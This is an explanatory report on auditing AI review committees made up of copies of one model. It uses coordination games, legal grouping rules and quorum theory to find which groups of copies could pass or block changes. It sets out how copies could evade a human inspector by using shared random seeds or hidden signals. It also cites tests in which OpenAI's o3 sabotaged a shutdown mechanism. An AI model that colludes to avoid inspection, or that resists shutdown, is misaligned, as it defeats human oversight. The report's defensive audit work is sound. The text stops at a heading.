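In Coalition Logic, a coalition can have the power to force an outcome even if it can't settle on one of several joint actions that would do so, as with the two rival changes. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* defines a stricter kind of ability for two agents who can't communicate. The definition assumes that neither agent will choose an action that is certain to fail. The pair can then guarantee a goal if one of them has an action that succeeds whichever remaining action the other chooses. Suppose two reviewers each pick change 1 or change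 2. If they succeed only when both pick change 1, they can guarantee success, because picking change 2 is certain to fail. If they also succeed when both pick change 2, neither choice is certain to fail, so they might pick different changes and can no longer guarantee success.

Abilities of this kind don't always combine either. The first reviewer can rule out "I pick 1, the other picks 2" by picking change 2, or the opposite split by picking change 1. To rule out both splits, the reviewers would have to pick the same change, which they can't guarantee. So superadditivity can fail for this kind of ability even when every combination of picks is possible.

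Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, give a test for larger teams. Each agent discards any strategy that is worse than another, given what it believes about the strategies its teammates have kept. The agents repeat this until they have no more strategies to discard, and the team has joint ability if every combination of the remaining strategies succeeds. When two changes are equally good, both reviewers keep both options, and two of the four combinations fail.

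Copies that break ties the same way never produce those two combinations. If the auditor counts only the combinations that can occur, as in general concurrent game frames, the copies pass the test and two strangers fail it. This adaptation of the test is an inference.

A shared habit can let copies coordinate when reasoning alone can't. In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) study players who consider only the structure of a game and ignore the names of the options. If swapping two options leaves the game unchanged, such players have no reason to prefer either. But if names put the players and options in order, the players can win every winnable game by always choosing the winning combination that comes first alphabetically. Strangers would have to agree on this rule in advance, whereas copies may have acquired a similar one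 in training, such as the habit of picking the first option on a list.

### Three games with two options

Three small games show where a common origin helps and where it hurts. In each, two agents choose between two options without communicating.

- In the matching game, they win if they pick the same option, like two reviewers who must settle on one of two rival changes.
- In the splitting game, they win if they pick different options, like two agents that must each disable a different alarm.
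- In the evasion game, they win if they pick the same option and an opponent picks the other one. For example, two reviewers might both back one of two faulty changes while a human inspects one of them closely.

The table gives the copies' chance of winning. In the evasion game, this is the chance they can guarantee against an opponent who knows how they choose but can't see the result of a random draw.

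| How the agents choose | Matching | Splitting | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coin tosses | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tied copies, predictable choice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tied copies, shared random seed | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Copies with distinct role labels, predictable rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If two identical copies each toss a fair coin to choose between two options, they choose differently half the time. Biased coins don't improve on this, because if each copy picks option 1 with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. With role labels, the copies can always choose differently by following a rule such as "agent 1 takes option 1, and agent 2 takes option 2". In the matching game, they can ignore their labels.

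Splitting up becomes harder with more agents. Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025), in *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, study players who choose among identical resources and do worse as more of them choose the same one. Players who can talk can agree to spread out, but those who can't choose each resource with equal probability. If four agents had to disable four alarms, one each, independent random choices would succeed in 24 of 256 cases, or about 9 percent. Tied copies would all choose the same alarm, but copies with different numbers could take one each.

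The 1/4 in the evasion game takes a short calculation. Let p and q be the probabilities that the two agents pick option 1. If the opponent picks option 2, the agents win when both pick option 1, which has probability pq. If the opponent picks option 1, they win with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The opponent knows p and q and makes whichever choice is worse for the agents, so they can guarantee only:

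min{pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)}

The product of these two numbers is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16 because neither factor can exceed 1/4. The smaller number is therefore at most 1/4, since two numbers above 1/4 would have a product above 1/16. The agents reach the limit of 1/4 when p = q = 1/2.

With a shared random seed, the agents always match and choose each option half the time, so they avoid the opponent half the time. They can't do better, because the chance that both pick option 1 and the chance that both pick option 2 add up to at most 1, and the opponent can always limit them to the smaller chance, which is at most half.

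In *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, Farina (2021) derives the same values for an equivalent game with pennies and shows that the order of commitment matters. If the opponent must commit to a random method first, its best method is to choose each option with equal probability. The agents then win half the time without shared randomness, since both can pick option 1.

In an audit, a human who inspects one of the two changes at random limits the agents to a 1/2 chance of success, however well they coordinate. To lower that chance further, the human needs to know how they choose. Copies are easier to predict than strangers because the human can run another copy of A on the same input. If A runs without randomness, the extra copy shows which change the others will back, and the human can reduce their chance to 0 by inspecting that one. This use of an extra copy is an inference from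 the games, not an established audit technique.

### Teams with and without a shared random signal

The theory behind the evasion game comes from von Stengel and Koller's *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997), which analyses a team whose members all receive the same payoff and face a single opponent. The members can plan their strategies together, but each must make its own random draws. According to Schulman and Vazirani's *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (2019), von Stengel and Koller mainly showed that the opponent always has a response to the team's best plan that forms a Nash equilibrium with it, meaning no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They also gave an example in which two teammates do worse because they have no shared source of randomness.

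Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, calculated how large this loss can be. They divide the payoff that the team can guarantee with shared randomness by the payoff it can guarantee without it. If there are n players, including the opponent, and each has m options, the ratio is at most:

m^(n − 2)

Some games reach this limit. With two agents, one opponent and two options, the limit is 2, which matches the ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 in the evasion game. In a version for the seven-reviewer committee, the human inspects one of two faulty changes, and lineage A succeeds only if all five of its members back the other one. With separate random draws, they can guarantee only a 1/32 probability of success. A shared seed raises this 16-fold to 1/2, provided that the fine-tuned version, F, uses the seed as the copies do.

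Planning together matters even without shared randomness. Basilico and colleagues show that players with the same goal who haven't planned together can do arbitrarily worse than a team that has, even with only two players and two options each. Copies may get some of the benefit of planning from their common training.

Agents can share a seed without sending each other messages. Farina describes teammates who meet before the game, write several joint plans and put each in an envelope. When the game starts, they only need to open the same envelope. They can choose it by using a signal they all see, such as the time on a clock, as the seed for a random number generator.

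Copies of A could get the plans from training or a shared prompt, and choose one using a timestamp or the number of the change. For example, they might all back the first change when the timestamp is even and the second when it is odd. Closing their communication channels wouldn't prevent this. But Schulman and Vazirani note that the signal must also be hidden from the opponent. A human who knows the rule and can see the timestamp can work out which change to inspect.

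This theory doesn't establish that language models use such rules. In the light game that Hayler and colleagues studied, separate runs of Claude Opus 4.5 usually chose opposite codes, so shared weights don't guarantee even a shared convention. The auditor has to test whether the copies follow a common rule.

### Why identical copies can't split up

Computer scientists know the problem in the splitting game from leader election, in which a network of processors must choose exactly one of themselves as leader. According to Aspnes's *Leader election*, Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that processors in a ring can't elect a leader if they start without distinct identities. Her result applies to deterministic processors, which always do the same thing in the same state.

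Itai and Rodeh describe Angluin's argument in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. In a ring of four identical processors, those opposite each other are always in the same state. If one decides that it is the leader, the one opposite does too, so the ring either gets two leaders or never finishes. The chapter *Leader Election* gives a short proof for rings in which all the processors act in step. They start in the same state, so in each round they all send and receive the same messages, perform the same calculation and end in the same state again.

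The result holds however many messages the processors exchange, so a communication channel alone doesn't let tied copies take different roles. An auditor who assumes that two copies can carry out any joint action because there is a channel between them would overestimate their power.

Itai and Rodeh describe two ways to choose a leader. If every processor has a unique number, the one with the highest number can lead. If not, each processor can use its own source of random numbers. In the simplest method, each of the a remaining processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/a. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several candidates, only they continue, and if there are none, they all try again. This takes about 2.44 rounds on average in large rings, and the formula for the average gives about 2.2 for four processors.

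But this method requires the processors to know how many of them there are and to count the volunteers. Reviewers who vote once, without seeing each other's votes, can't do that count or try again.

A similar problem could arise on the committee. Suppose that a faulty change would attract less attention if exactly one copy of A rejected it, because the vote would then look contested. If F and B approve the change, three approvals from the four copies are enough to pass it. Copies with identical input and no randomness all vote the same way, so they can't produce a single dissenter. If each copy instead rejects the change with probability 1/4, independently of the others, exactly one does so with probability:

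4 × 1/4 × (3/4)³ = 27/64

That is about 42 percent. If the copies have numbers and share the rule "number 4 rejects", they succeed every time.

### What makes copies different in practice

Real copies rarely receive exactly the same input. The table lists differences that could let them take separate roles. Angluin's theorem is about simple processors, so applying it to prompts and language models is an inference.

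| Difference | How it could let copies act differently | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Names or numbers | A shared rule gives each name a part | Prompts, account names and file paths that the copies can see |
| Prompts | Each prompt contains a different part | Full text of every prompt |
| Position in a workflow | A later copy sees an earlier choice and complements it | Order of actions and what each copy can read |
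| Sampling randomness | Separate draws produce different choices by chance | Randomness settings and seeds |
| Data or tools | Different material or abilities favour different choices | Inputs, search results and permissions |

A1 to A4 are the auditor's labels for the four copies of A. They help the copies take different actions only if similar labels appear in the prompts or elsewhere in the input.

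Copies can carry out a joint plan that none of them knows in full if someone writes each copy's part into its prompt. Duijf and Broersen (2016), in *Representing Strategies*, make this point about coalitions in a formal logic, where each member need only know its own part of the joint strategy. An auditor who questions the copies one by one may therefore find that none can describe the plan they are carrying out. Reading all the prompts together is more likely to reveal it.

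An agent's position in the order of moves can matter as much as a label. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) extends a relative of Coalition Logic to agents that move in a fixed order and see earlier choices. In one of its examples, agent b wins only by choosing the counterpart of agent a's action. Agent b can guarantee this if a acts first, but not if they act simultaneously. More generally, a coalition keeps all its powers if its members see at least the outsiders' choices they saw before. In the evasion game, copies can win every time if, before voting, they learn which change the human inspected.

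In this logic, a coalition's abilities don't depend on whether its members see each other's choices, because the definition of ability already assumes that they can follow a joint plan. If copies have no such plan, their success can depend on seeing each other's choices. In the splitting game, for example, if A2 sees A1's choice, A2 can take the other option.

Differences in tools can also determine roles. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm give the example of three robbers who get separated before a burglary. Casper has a crowbar for the front door, Jonathan has a lantern for the dark basement, and Jesper has a ladder that they need whichever way they enter. They succeed if Jesper meets Casper at the front door or Jonathan in the basement. Casper and Jonathan can each help at only one entrance, so if each goes there, Jesper can choose either. Copies with different tool permissions could divide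 up a task in the same way, even if their prompts are identical.

Even the order of a list can act as a label. Two copies that always pick the first option will choose differently if one of them gets the two options in reverse order. The order doesn't affect copies that choose by content, for example by picking the change with the lower number.

An operator can't prevent both matching and splitting just by making copies more or less alike. Removing every difference makes splitting impossible, but the copies can still match. Names and specialised prompts may reduce accidental agreement, but they also give the copies a way to divide up a task. So the operator has to decide which dangerous outcomes matter most.

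### Questions for each dangerous outcome

The auditor can start from a list of outcomes that the committee must prevent, such as passing a change with a hidden flaw, and ask these questions about each one:

- Do the copies have to act alike, act differently, or act alike while avoiding someone's check? The answer determines which of the three games is the closest model.
- Is there more than one equally good way to produce the outcome? If so, the copies need a common way to choose between them.
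- What can each copy see that the others can't? Any such difference might assign roles, including names, tools and the order of a list.
- Can a copy see another's choice before it acts? If it can, the copies may be able to split without labels or a prior plan.
- What can all the copies see that the person checking them can't? Such a signal could serve as a shared random seed.
- Can the person checking them predict their choice, for example by running another copy on the same input? If so, a shared habit makes the copies easier to catch.

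The answers can differ within one group. On the committee, all four copies of A have the same system prompt, but only A1 and A2 consult the security database. Suppose A1 and A2 receive identical results from it, all four copies run without randomness, and nothing else differs between the copies. Then A1 and A2 always vote alike, and so do A3 and A4. The four can all approve a change, all reject it, or split two against two, but they can't split three against one. If they split two against two, the change can pass only if F, B and the human all approve it.

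## Decide what evidence makes a group of copies count as a coalition

Every group of reviewers already has a row in the table of powers, so the auditor must decide which groups to list as able to act together. The evidence is often incomplete, because the table of common causes can reveal a link without showing how strong it is, and copies may coordinate under one prompt but not under another. The auditor therefore needs a default, either presuming that copies can act together until someone shows otherwise or leaving them off the list until there is evidence that they can. On the seven-reviewer committee, the default could determine whether the auditor lists lineage A as a group of five, which can pass a change, or a group of four, which can only block one.

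### Reasons to presume joint action

An auditor of power doesn't need to wait until copies have acted together, because copies that have never done so might still be able to. But the auditor does need to identify how they could. The table of powers already includes all 21 groups of five that could pass a change, so a list of coalitions is useful only if it picks out groups that have some means of acting together.

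Copies that share weights or a prompt may coordinate without exchanging messages, so an auditor who requires messages as evidence would clear the groups that are hardest to detect. Other evidence includes past votes, configuration files and coordination tests, but the operator or the developer holds most of it. If the auditor lists a group as a coalition only after finding evidence, a company with poor records gets a better result than one with good records. If the auditor instead presumes that the copies are a coalition, the company needs good records to rebut the presumption.

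Control over the copies is a stronger reason to count them as a coalition. Someone who can replace the weights behind four reviewers can make all four vote the same way, even if they have disagreed in every test so far. The auditor can establish this control by checking who has write access to the weights file, without any evidence about how the copies behave. But it doesn't show that the copies would act together if nobody interfered.

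### Reasons to require evidence

Copies often fail coordination tests, as separate runs of Claude Opus 4.5 did in the light game. These failures are evidence against assuming that copies can settle on a common choice or divide up roles. They are much weaker evidence against assuming that copies can all approve the same faulty change, because that only requires them to vote the same way.

A broad presumption could also make the auditor's list useless. If overlapping training data were enough to presume a coalition, all six AI reviewers would form one group, but so would one instance each of six unrelated models. The list would no longer distinguish a committee full of copies from a diverse one. Across a whole economy, every instance of a popular model would belong to a single coalition.

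An audit concerns a particular decision. A copy of A that writes emails for another company has no vote on the committee, so it adds nothing to the group's power over that decision. The auditor also needs to limit which common causes trigger the presumption, since almost all language models have something in common.

### Copies with different users or separate goals

Copies may also have different goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) examine this problem for legal liability in *How to Count AIs*. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which divides AI systems into agents with stable and coherent goals. Thick identity matters to them because a penalty deters an agent only if it affects that agent's own goals.

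The paper's example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each is happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna can accept the punishment while Betty keeps behaving badly. The law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

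Copies of a model could resemble either pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues note that many goals are indexical, meaning they count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. A model trained to be helpful may want to be the one that helps the user, not merely want the user to get help. Two copies with this goal could be rivals despite having identical weights.

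There is little evidence about the preferences of real copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt warned that the computer held "the only copy of you" and that the model would "never run again", resistance increased in the models that already resisted. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the warning introduced both the absence of other copies and a permanent end. A fairer comparison would keep the threat to the running instance the same and change only whether other copies exist.

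Whether copies have separate goals matters less for an audit of power than for liability. Someone who controls the weights can steer the copies regardless of their goals, and copies with tied actions vote alike even if each cares only about itself. Selfish goals can also produce a joint vote. If every copy wants to be on the winning side and expects the others to approve, they will all approve. Copies that serve different users are less likely to share an aim, but the developer can still alter every copy.

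Separate goals are therefore a good reason not to presume that copies will help each other at their own expense, but a poor reason to ignore shared control, which requires only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues consider thick identity an unsolved problem and propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate. Its AI managers would have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because the A-corp could lose its money and computing power if they made a mistake. If that worked, access to the certificate would be evidence of shared goals, but no A-corps exist for an auditor to examine.

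### What triggers grouping in law

Regulators face a similar choice when they decide whether separate companies or investors are acting as one. The table compares the main conditions in three areas of law. None of these rules was written for copies of an AI model, so applying them to an audit is an inference.

| Rules | What is enough to group the parties | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| UK takeovers | One company controls another, or both have the same controller. Control means 30% of votes or a majority of equity. A 30% equity stake is also enough. | Evidence to the contrary, for example that a third party holds most of the votes |
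| EU banking: control | A majority of votes, power to appoint most of the board, or dominant influence | Proof, in exceptional cases, that the clients are not a single risk |
| EU banking: dependence | Financial trouble at one client would probably spread to another, or both rely on one irreplaceable source for most of their funding | Proof that trouble would not spread, for example because a replacement is easy to find |
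| US federal competition law | Evidence of an agreement, beyond parallel conduct | An independent explanation for the conduct |
| California, shared pricing algorithms | An agreement that involves the algorithm, or coercion to adopt its prices | Absence of both agreement and coercion |
| New York, rent-setting software | Knowingly or recklessly following a tool that coordinates landlords | Use of a tool that relies only on the landlord's own data |

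In UK takeovers, investors who act in concert must count their shares together, and may have to make an offer for the company if the total reaches 30 percent of the votes. The Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of “acting in concert” and related matters* (2022) defines them as people who cooperate over control of a company under "an agreement or understanding (whether formal or informal)". The Panel presumes that certain categories of people are cooperating "unless the contrary is established". In February 2023 it raised the threshold for applying this presumption to related companies from 20 to 30 percent, in line with its definition of control.

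The Takeover Panel reverses the burden of proof only for people who have a significant degree of common interest. It explains that it would otherwise have to establish in every case whether each person was cooperating, which would be "unworkable in practice". This reasoning applies well to a developer who controls several reviewers, but less well to the reviewers themselves, because copies of A don't own stakes in each other.

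EU bank rules come closer to the problem of copies, because clients can form a group without cooperating or intending anything. The rules limit how much a bank can lend to clients that might fail together. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2018), quotes the legal definition of a group, which treats clients linked by control as a single risk "unless it is shown otherwise". Other clients form a group if one client's financial problems would probably spread to the rest. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1728* (2024) lists circumstances that meet these conditions and requires banks to assume a single risk when they can't tell which kind of connection applies.

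The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on connected clients* (2026) contain an example with the same structure as a shared weights file. Clients B, C and D all depend on company A, but not on each other. A bank must put B, C and D in one group, even if it has lent nothing to A. The developer of model A is in a similar position to company A, since it has no seat on the committee but can affect four of the reviewers.

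To prevent one giant group, the bank rules also don't group clients merely because they work in the same region or industry, although a recession there could hurt them all. Banks manage that risk separately. An auditor can treat overlapping training data the same way, by not grouping models merely because of it and separately measuring how often they make the same mistakes.

Competition law starts from the opposite default. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a case can't proceed if the complaint only describes parallel conduct and asserts a conspiracy. Competitors may raise prices at the same time because their costs have risen, just as seven reviewers may all reject a change because it is obviously bad. Shared software makes this standard harder to apply, since competitors can follow the same recommendation without contacting each other. According to an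 analysis by the California Legislature, federal courts have often dismissed cases about such software because the initial complaints didn't meet strict requirements.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, lowers that barrier. According to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, a complaint no longer has to contain facts that tend to exclude independent action. The law covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Using such a method doesn't prove an agreement, and a plaintiff must still show either an agreement or coercion. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that a coercion claim requires no agreement and that tools using only public data aren't exempt.

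New York went further for rented housing. Its law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*, makes it "an unlawful agreement" for a landlord to follow software that performs a "coordinating function" when setting rents, if the landlord acts knowingly or with reckless disregard. The landlords don't have to communicate with each other. Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) advises that tools using a single landlord's data are generally safe, while those that pool data from unrelated landlords are risky. The law took effect in December 2025, when Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) described its enforcement as uncertain.

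An auditor can treat a shared tool as grounds for an investigation before there is enough evidence for a finding, as in California. A shared tool together with a further fact, such as pooled data, can be enough for a finding, as in New York. Identical votes alone are not enough to justify either an investigation or a finding.

The consequences of a finding also affect how much evidence it needs. A finding under competition law can lead to penalties, whereas a bank that groups two clients has to limit its lending to them. An audit finding that leads to an extra human review is closer to the bank's decision, so it is easier to justify presuming that the copies form a coalition. An auditor who accuses a developer of arranging the votes should have evidence of that.

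### What rebuts a presumption

A presumption is fair only if the other side has a realistic way to rebut it. The Takeover Panel rejects the easiest rebuttal, a promise not to cooperate, because anyone could make one to escape the presumption. The Panel is also cautious about claims that two parties have no relationship or don't know each other's intentions, because the parties usually can't prove this and could start cooperating later. A vendor's statement that its copies don't coordinate deserves the same caution, as does a copy's own answer when asked whether they do.

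The Panel gives more weight to how the parties are organised. It may treat a government and a state-owned company as separate if the company has its own investment mandate and governance, separate management, and separate operations. For an AI reviewer, the equivalents would be its own instructions, an administrator who doesn't control the other reviewers, and separate files and storage, all of which the auditor can check.

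EU banks can likewise treat a controlled company as separate in exceptional cases. The EBA gives the example of a company set up to hold particular assets. The bank must check, among other things, whether the parent's creditors could reach those assets if the parent failed, and whether the company relies on the parent for funding. Legal separation would not be enough if the two could still fail together. Similarly, two models in separate files may still make the same mistakes.

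The Takeover Code also deals with chains of ownership, which resemble a line of fine-tuned models. If one company holds 30 percent of a second, which holds 30 percent of a third, the Panel presumes that the first controls the third when the stakes carry votes. If the stakes are purely financial, the Panel multiplies them to get 9 percent, well below the threshold. Something similar may hold for models, since a hidden trigger can survive fine-tuning while ordinary shared errors become less common with each round of training. An auditor should therefore assess steering and shared errors separately for a distant descendant.

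### A graded rule

How much evidence the auditor needs depends partly on the harm at stake. Suppose a safeguard, such as an extra human review, costs c per change and always works. Let h be the damage if a group jointly passes a harmful change, and p the chance that this happens on any one change without the safeguard. The safeguard is worth its cost if:

p × h > c, or equivalently p > c/h

If a review costs $200 and the damage would be $4,000, the threshold is 5 percent. The company could show with 95 percent confidence that p is lower if the group never passed a harmful change in 59 realistic, independent trials. If the damage would be $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.02 percent, and the company would need about 15,000 such trials. Tests are therefore rarely a practical way to rebut a presumption when the harm would be severe. At any level of harm, tests of the current weights don't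 show what someone with access could do by changing them.

The formula alone would bring back the giant coalition. If the harm is severe enough, even a tiny chance that unrelated models make the same mistake exceeds the threshold. The rule therefore also has to depend on the kind of common cause:

| Common cause | Limited, reversible harm | Severe or irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| One party can alter all the agents | Presume joint action unless records show that the party can't make changes alone | Presume joint action unless the auditor has verified this directly |
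| Identical weights | Presume that copies can vote alike unless tests with the real prompts show otherwise | Presume that copies can vote alike, whatever the tests show |
| Fine-tuning or distillation from the same model | Require evidence, such as a high rate of joint mistakes | Presume that they can vote alike unless there is evidence against both steering and shared errors |
| Overlapping training data only | Don't list the group | Require evidence of joint action, and measure shared errors separately |

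The presumptions about weights and descent cover only voting alike. To list copies as able to take different roles, the auditor should identify something that could assign those roles, such as names in the prompts. The auditor should also decide which harms count as severe before seeing any test results. The EBA uses a fixed threshold for a related purpose, requiring banks to investigate economic links more thoroughly when their lending to one client exceeds 5 percent of their Tier 1 (core) capital.

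This rule is an inference from the legal comparisons and the cost calculation, and nobody has tested it in audits. Two auditors could apply it to the same committee and disagree, just as the EBA accepts that banks may disagree when they judge economic links. If auditors recorded the evidence, the default and the reason for any rebuttal, others could see where their judgments differ.

### The fine-tuned reviewer

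The fine-tuned version, F, belongs to more than one candidate group. One administrator can edit the prompts of all six AI reviewers, including F, so the auditor lists the six together at every level of harm. F's separate weights are not a reason to exclude it, because the administrator can still change its instructions. The company could rebut the grouping by requiring a second person to approve every prompt edit.

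A's developer can replace the weights of the four copies but not F's file. Once the auditor has checked these permissions, the presumption about direct control applies only to those four reviewers. Whether F's descent puts it in the same group depends on the change under review.

For a correction to the documentation, which is easy to reverse, the auditor needs evidence before adding F. Suppose the company tests the models on 200 old changes that reviewers should have rejected, and A, F and B each wrongly approve 20. If their errors were independent, any two models would share about 2 wrong approvals. If A shares 12 with F but only 4 with B, the auditor has good evidence for listing F with the copies. If A shares 4 with each, F is no closer to A than the unrelated model B is, so the auditor leaves F out.

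For a change to the payment system, the auditor starts by listing F with the four copies, which gives the group the five votes it needs to pass the change. Even if A and F share only 4 mistakes, the test can't rule out a hidden trigger that someone placed in A before the fine-tuning. Unless the company also has a much larger test for shared errors and evidence that nobody tampered with that version of A, F stays in the group for payment changes, even if the auditor has left it out for documentation.

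Any rebuttal applies only to the version of F that the auditor examined. Banks have to check for new links between clients at periodic loan reviews and before substantially increasing a loan. The natural times to recheck F are a new round of fine-tuning, a change of host, and any proposal to let the committee decide on more dangerous changes.

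## Recompute the decisive coalitions and change the voting rule

The standard count of 21 minimal decisive coalitions is misleading once the auditor has listed groups that may act together. The auditor can recount using methods from research on distributed computing. This involves listing the sets of reviewers that may fail together, finding the fewest causes of failure that could get a change passed or blocked, and repeating the calculation for each voting rule the company could adopt. These methods were designed for other problems, so applying them to copies of a model is an inference.

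### Sets that may fail together

Operators often store the same data on several servers so that it survives if some of them fail. They usually assume that at most f of the n servers fail, and that any f of them might. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, replaced the number f with a list of sets of servers, which they called a fail-prone system, and assumed that all the servers that fail at one time belong to one of these sets. Their examples include servers under the same administrator and servers with identical hardware and software. A failed server can do anything, including lie, so the list also covers servers that an attacker has taken over.

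An auditor who assumes that any two of the seven reviewers may fail would list all 21 pairs. One who groups the copies of A together would instead list {A1, A2, A3, A4}, {F}, {B} and {human}. This second list allows for four failures at once but rules out a joint failure of F and B.

Malkhi and Reiter asked when a system can cope with every set on its list. A quorum is a set of servers that can decide for the whole system. Whichever listed set fails, some quorum must avoid it, so that the system can still make decisions. Any two quorums must also share at least one working server, so that they can't make contradictory decisions. Both requirements can hold if and only if no three listed sets cover all the servers:

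X ∪ Y ∪ Z ≠ U for all listed sets X, Y and Z, where U is the set of all servers

To see why, suppose that either X or Y might fail. The servers outside X must then include a quorum, and so must the servers outside Y. These two quorums can overlap only in servers that belong to neither X nor Y. If Z contained all of those, every server in the overlap might be faulty and could send the two quorums conflicting messages. Conversely, if no three sets cover everything, the complements of the listed sets work as quorums. When any f servers may fail, three sets contain at most 3f servers, so the condition becomes n > 3f.

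Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, found the same condition for a different task, in which players compute a result together without revealing their inputs. If dishonest players can break the rules, the condition is that no three of the sets that might collude cover all the players. If they only pool what they see, it is enough that no two of these sets cover all the players. Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, point out that the two lines of work independently arrived at the same kind of list.

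The three-set condition guarantees that a safe rule exists, but the committee's current rule may not be one. With the four copies grouped, any three of the four listed sets leave out at least one reviewer, so the condition holds. Under the current rule, however, if the copies fail, the three remaining reviewers are too few to pass anything. Two sets of five approvers can also have only copies of A in common, as {A1, A2, A3, F, B} and {A1, A2, A3, A4, human} do. For lists like this one, Malkhi and Reiter count each group as a single voter, which here means that three of the four groups must agree.

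A committee can often manage with a weaker condition. If each reviewer votes once and everyone reads the votes from the same log, no reviewer can tell different people different things. The rule then only has to prevent each listed set from passing or blocking a change alone. Such a rule exists if and only if no two listed sets cover the committee. Suppose two listed sets, X and Y, did cover it. To prevent X from blocking a change alone, the rule must let the reviewers outside X pass it when X refuses. Those reviewers all belong to Y, so Y could pass a change alone. If no two listed sets cover the committee, a safe rule is to pass a change when everyone outside at least one listed set approves it. This argument follows from the definitions but doesn't come from an audit standard.

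The auditor therefore needs to check how the votes are sent. The three-set condition applies if reviewers report separately to several systems that might receive different answers. If failed members could also alter other members' data without detection, Malkhi and Reiter require that no *four* sets cover everyone, and even the committee's four groups don't meet that condition. Digital signatures on the votes avoid this stricter requirement. Malkhi and Reiter also warn that listing the failures a system can survive reveals which ones it can't, so a company may not want to publish the auditor's list.

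### The structural cut

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, study committees of AI agents that approve risky actions, such as deleting a database. They start from causes instead of sets of failed members. For each cause c, let D(c) be the set of reviewers that it can reach. The structural cut, κ, is the smallest number of causes that together reach every member of some minimal decisive coalition W:

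κ = min { |K| : W ⊆ ⋃ D(c) over all c in K, for some minimal decisive W }

Here K is a set of causes and |K| is its size. Each reviewer also has a private cause, such as a misreading of the code, that reaches no other reviewer, so some set of causes always reaches a decisive coalition. If the rule requires m approvals, any m reviewers are decisive, so the auditor only has to find the smallest number of causes that together reach at least m reviewers.

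The size of the largest group gives a quick estimate. If no single cause reaches more than r reviewers, then:

⌈m/r⌉ ≤ κ ≤ m

The brackets mean rounding up. A set of k causes reaches at most k × r reviewers, so reaching m reviewers takes at least m/r causes. The upper limit holds because m private causes are always enough. When groups overlap, the cut can exceed the lower limit. Suppose one cause reaches the four copies of A, another reaches A1, A2, F and B, and all seven reviewers must approve. The lower limit is 2, but those two causes don't reach the human, so the cut is 3.

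A committee of any size can have a cut of 1, as He and Yu prove. If one cause reaches every reviewer, it reaches every decisive coalition, so the cut is at most 1. The cut can't be 0, because every decisive coalition has at least one member. By this measure, a thousand reviewers who all read the same faulty data source are no better protected than one reviewer.

Adding reviewers without raising the threshold never increases the cut either. Any five reviewers who could pass a change before can still pass it, and each cause still reaches the reviewers it reached before, so every set of causes that was sufficient remains sufficient. The cut may fall. With the four copies of A grouped and F separate, reaching five reviewers takes two causes. If the company adds a fifth copy of A and keeps the five-vote rule, one cause is enough. Adding an unrelated eighth reviewer instead would leave the cut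 at 2.

The cut also can't rise when the auditor discovers another common cause, since every set of causes that worked before is still available. So the cut depends on which causes the auditor looked for. Finding the exact cut can take a computer a very long time for a large committee with many overlapping causes, but it is easy to do by hand for seven reviewers.

A cause can reach a reviewer without misleading it, so a cut of 1 doesn't mean that a single cause will get an unsafe change approved. He and Yu prove that at least κ of the listed causes must occur for an unsafe change to pass. The proof assumes that approving an unsafe change is always an error, that every such error comes from a listed cause that occurred, and that the auditor has identified every reviewer each cause reaches. When the auditor isn't sure whether two reviewers share a source, He and Yu recommend assuming that they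 do.

### From shared errors to deliberate action

The reviewers in He and Yu's paper are honest and make mistakes because their evidence is faulty. The paper is not about collusion, but its calculation also works for steering because it uses only the list of reviewers that each cause reaches. The auditor can compute the cut twice from the table of common causes, once with the entries marked E (shared errors) and once with those marked S (steering). In the steering version, κ is the smallest number of causes that someone would have to control to pass a change.

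The guarantee carries over less well, because it holds only if every wrong approval comes from a fault. Copies that vote together because each expects the others to may have no fault in their data, prompt or weights. The auditor can allow for this by treating each group on the list of coalitions as a separate cause of wrong approvals.

He and Yu also treat rejection as the safe result, and their system accepts a rejection without further checks. But someone who controls several reviewers may want to block a change, for example a security fix that would remove their access. The auditor should therefore extend He and Yu's method by also computing a blocking cut, the smallest number of causes that together reach a blocking coalition.

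A given cut also protects less against an attacker than against accidents. Two unrelated faults may rarely occur on the same day, but an attacker who can cause both will cause them together.

### The seven reviewers, recounted

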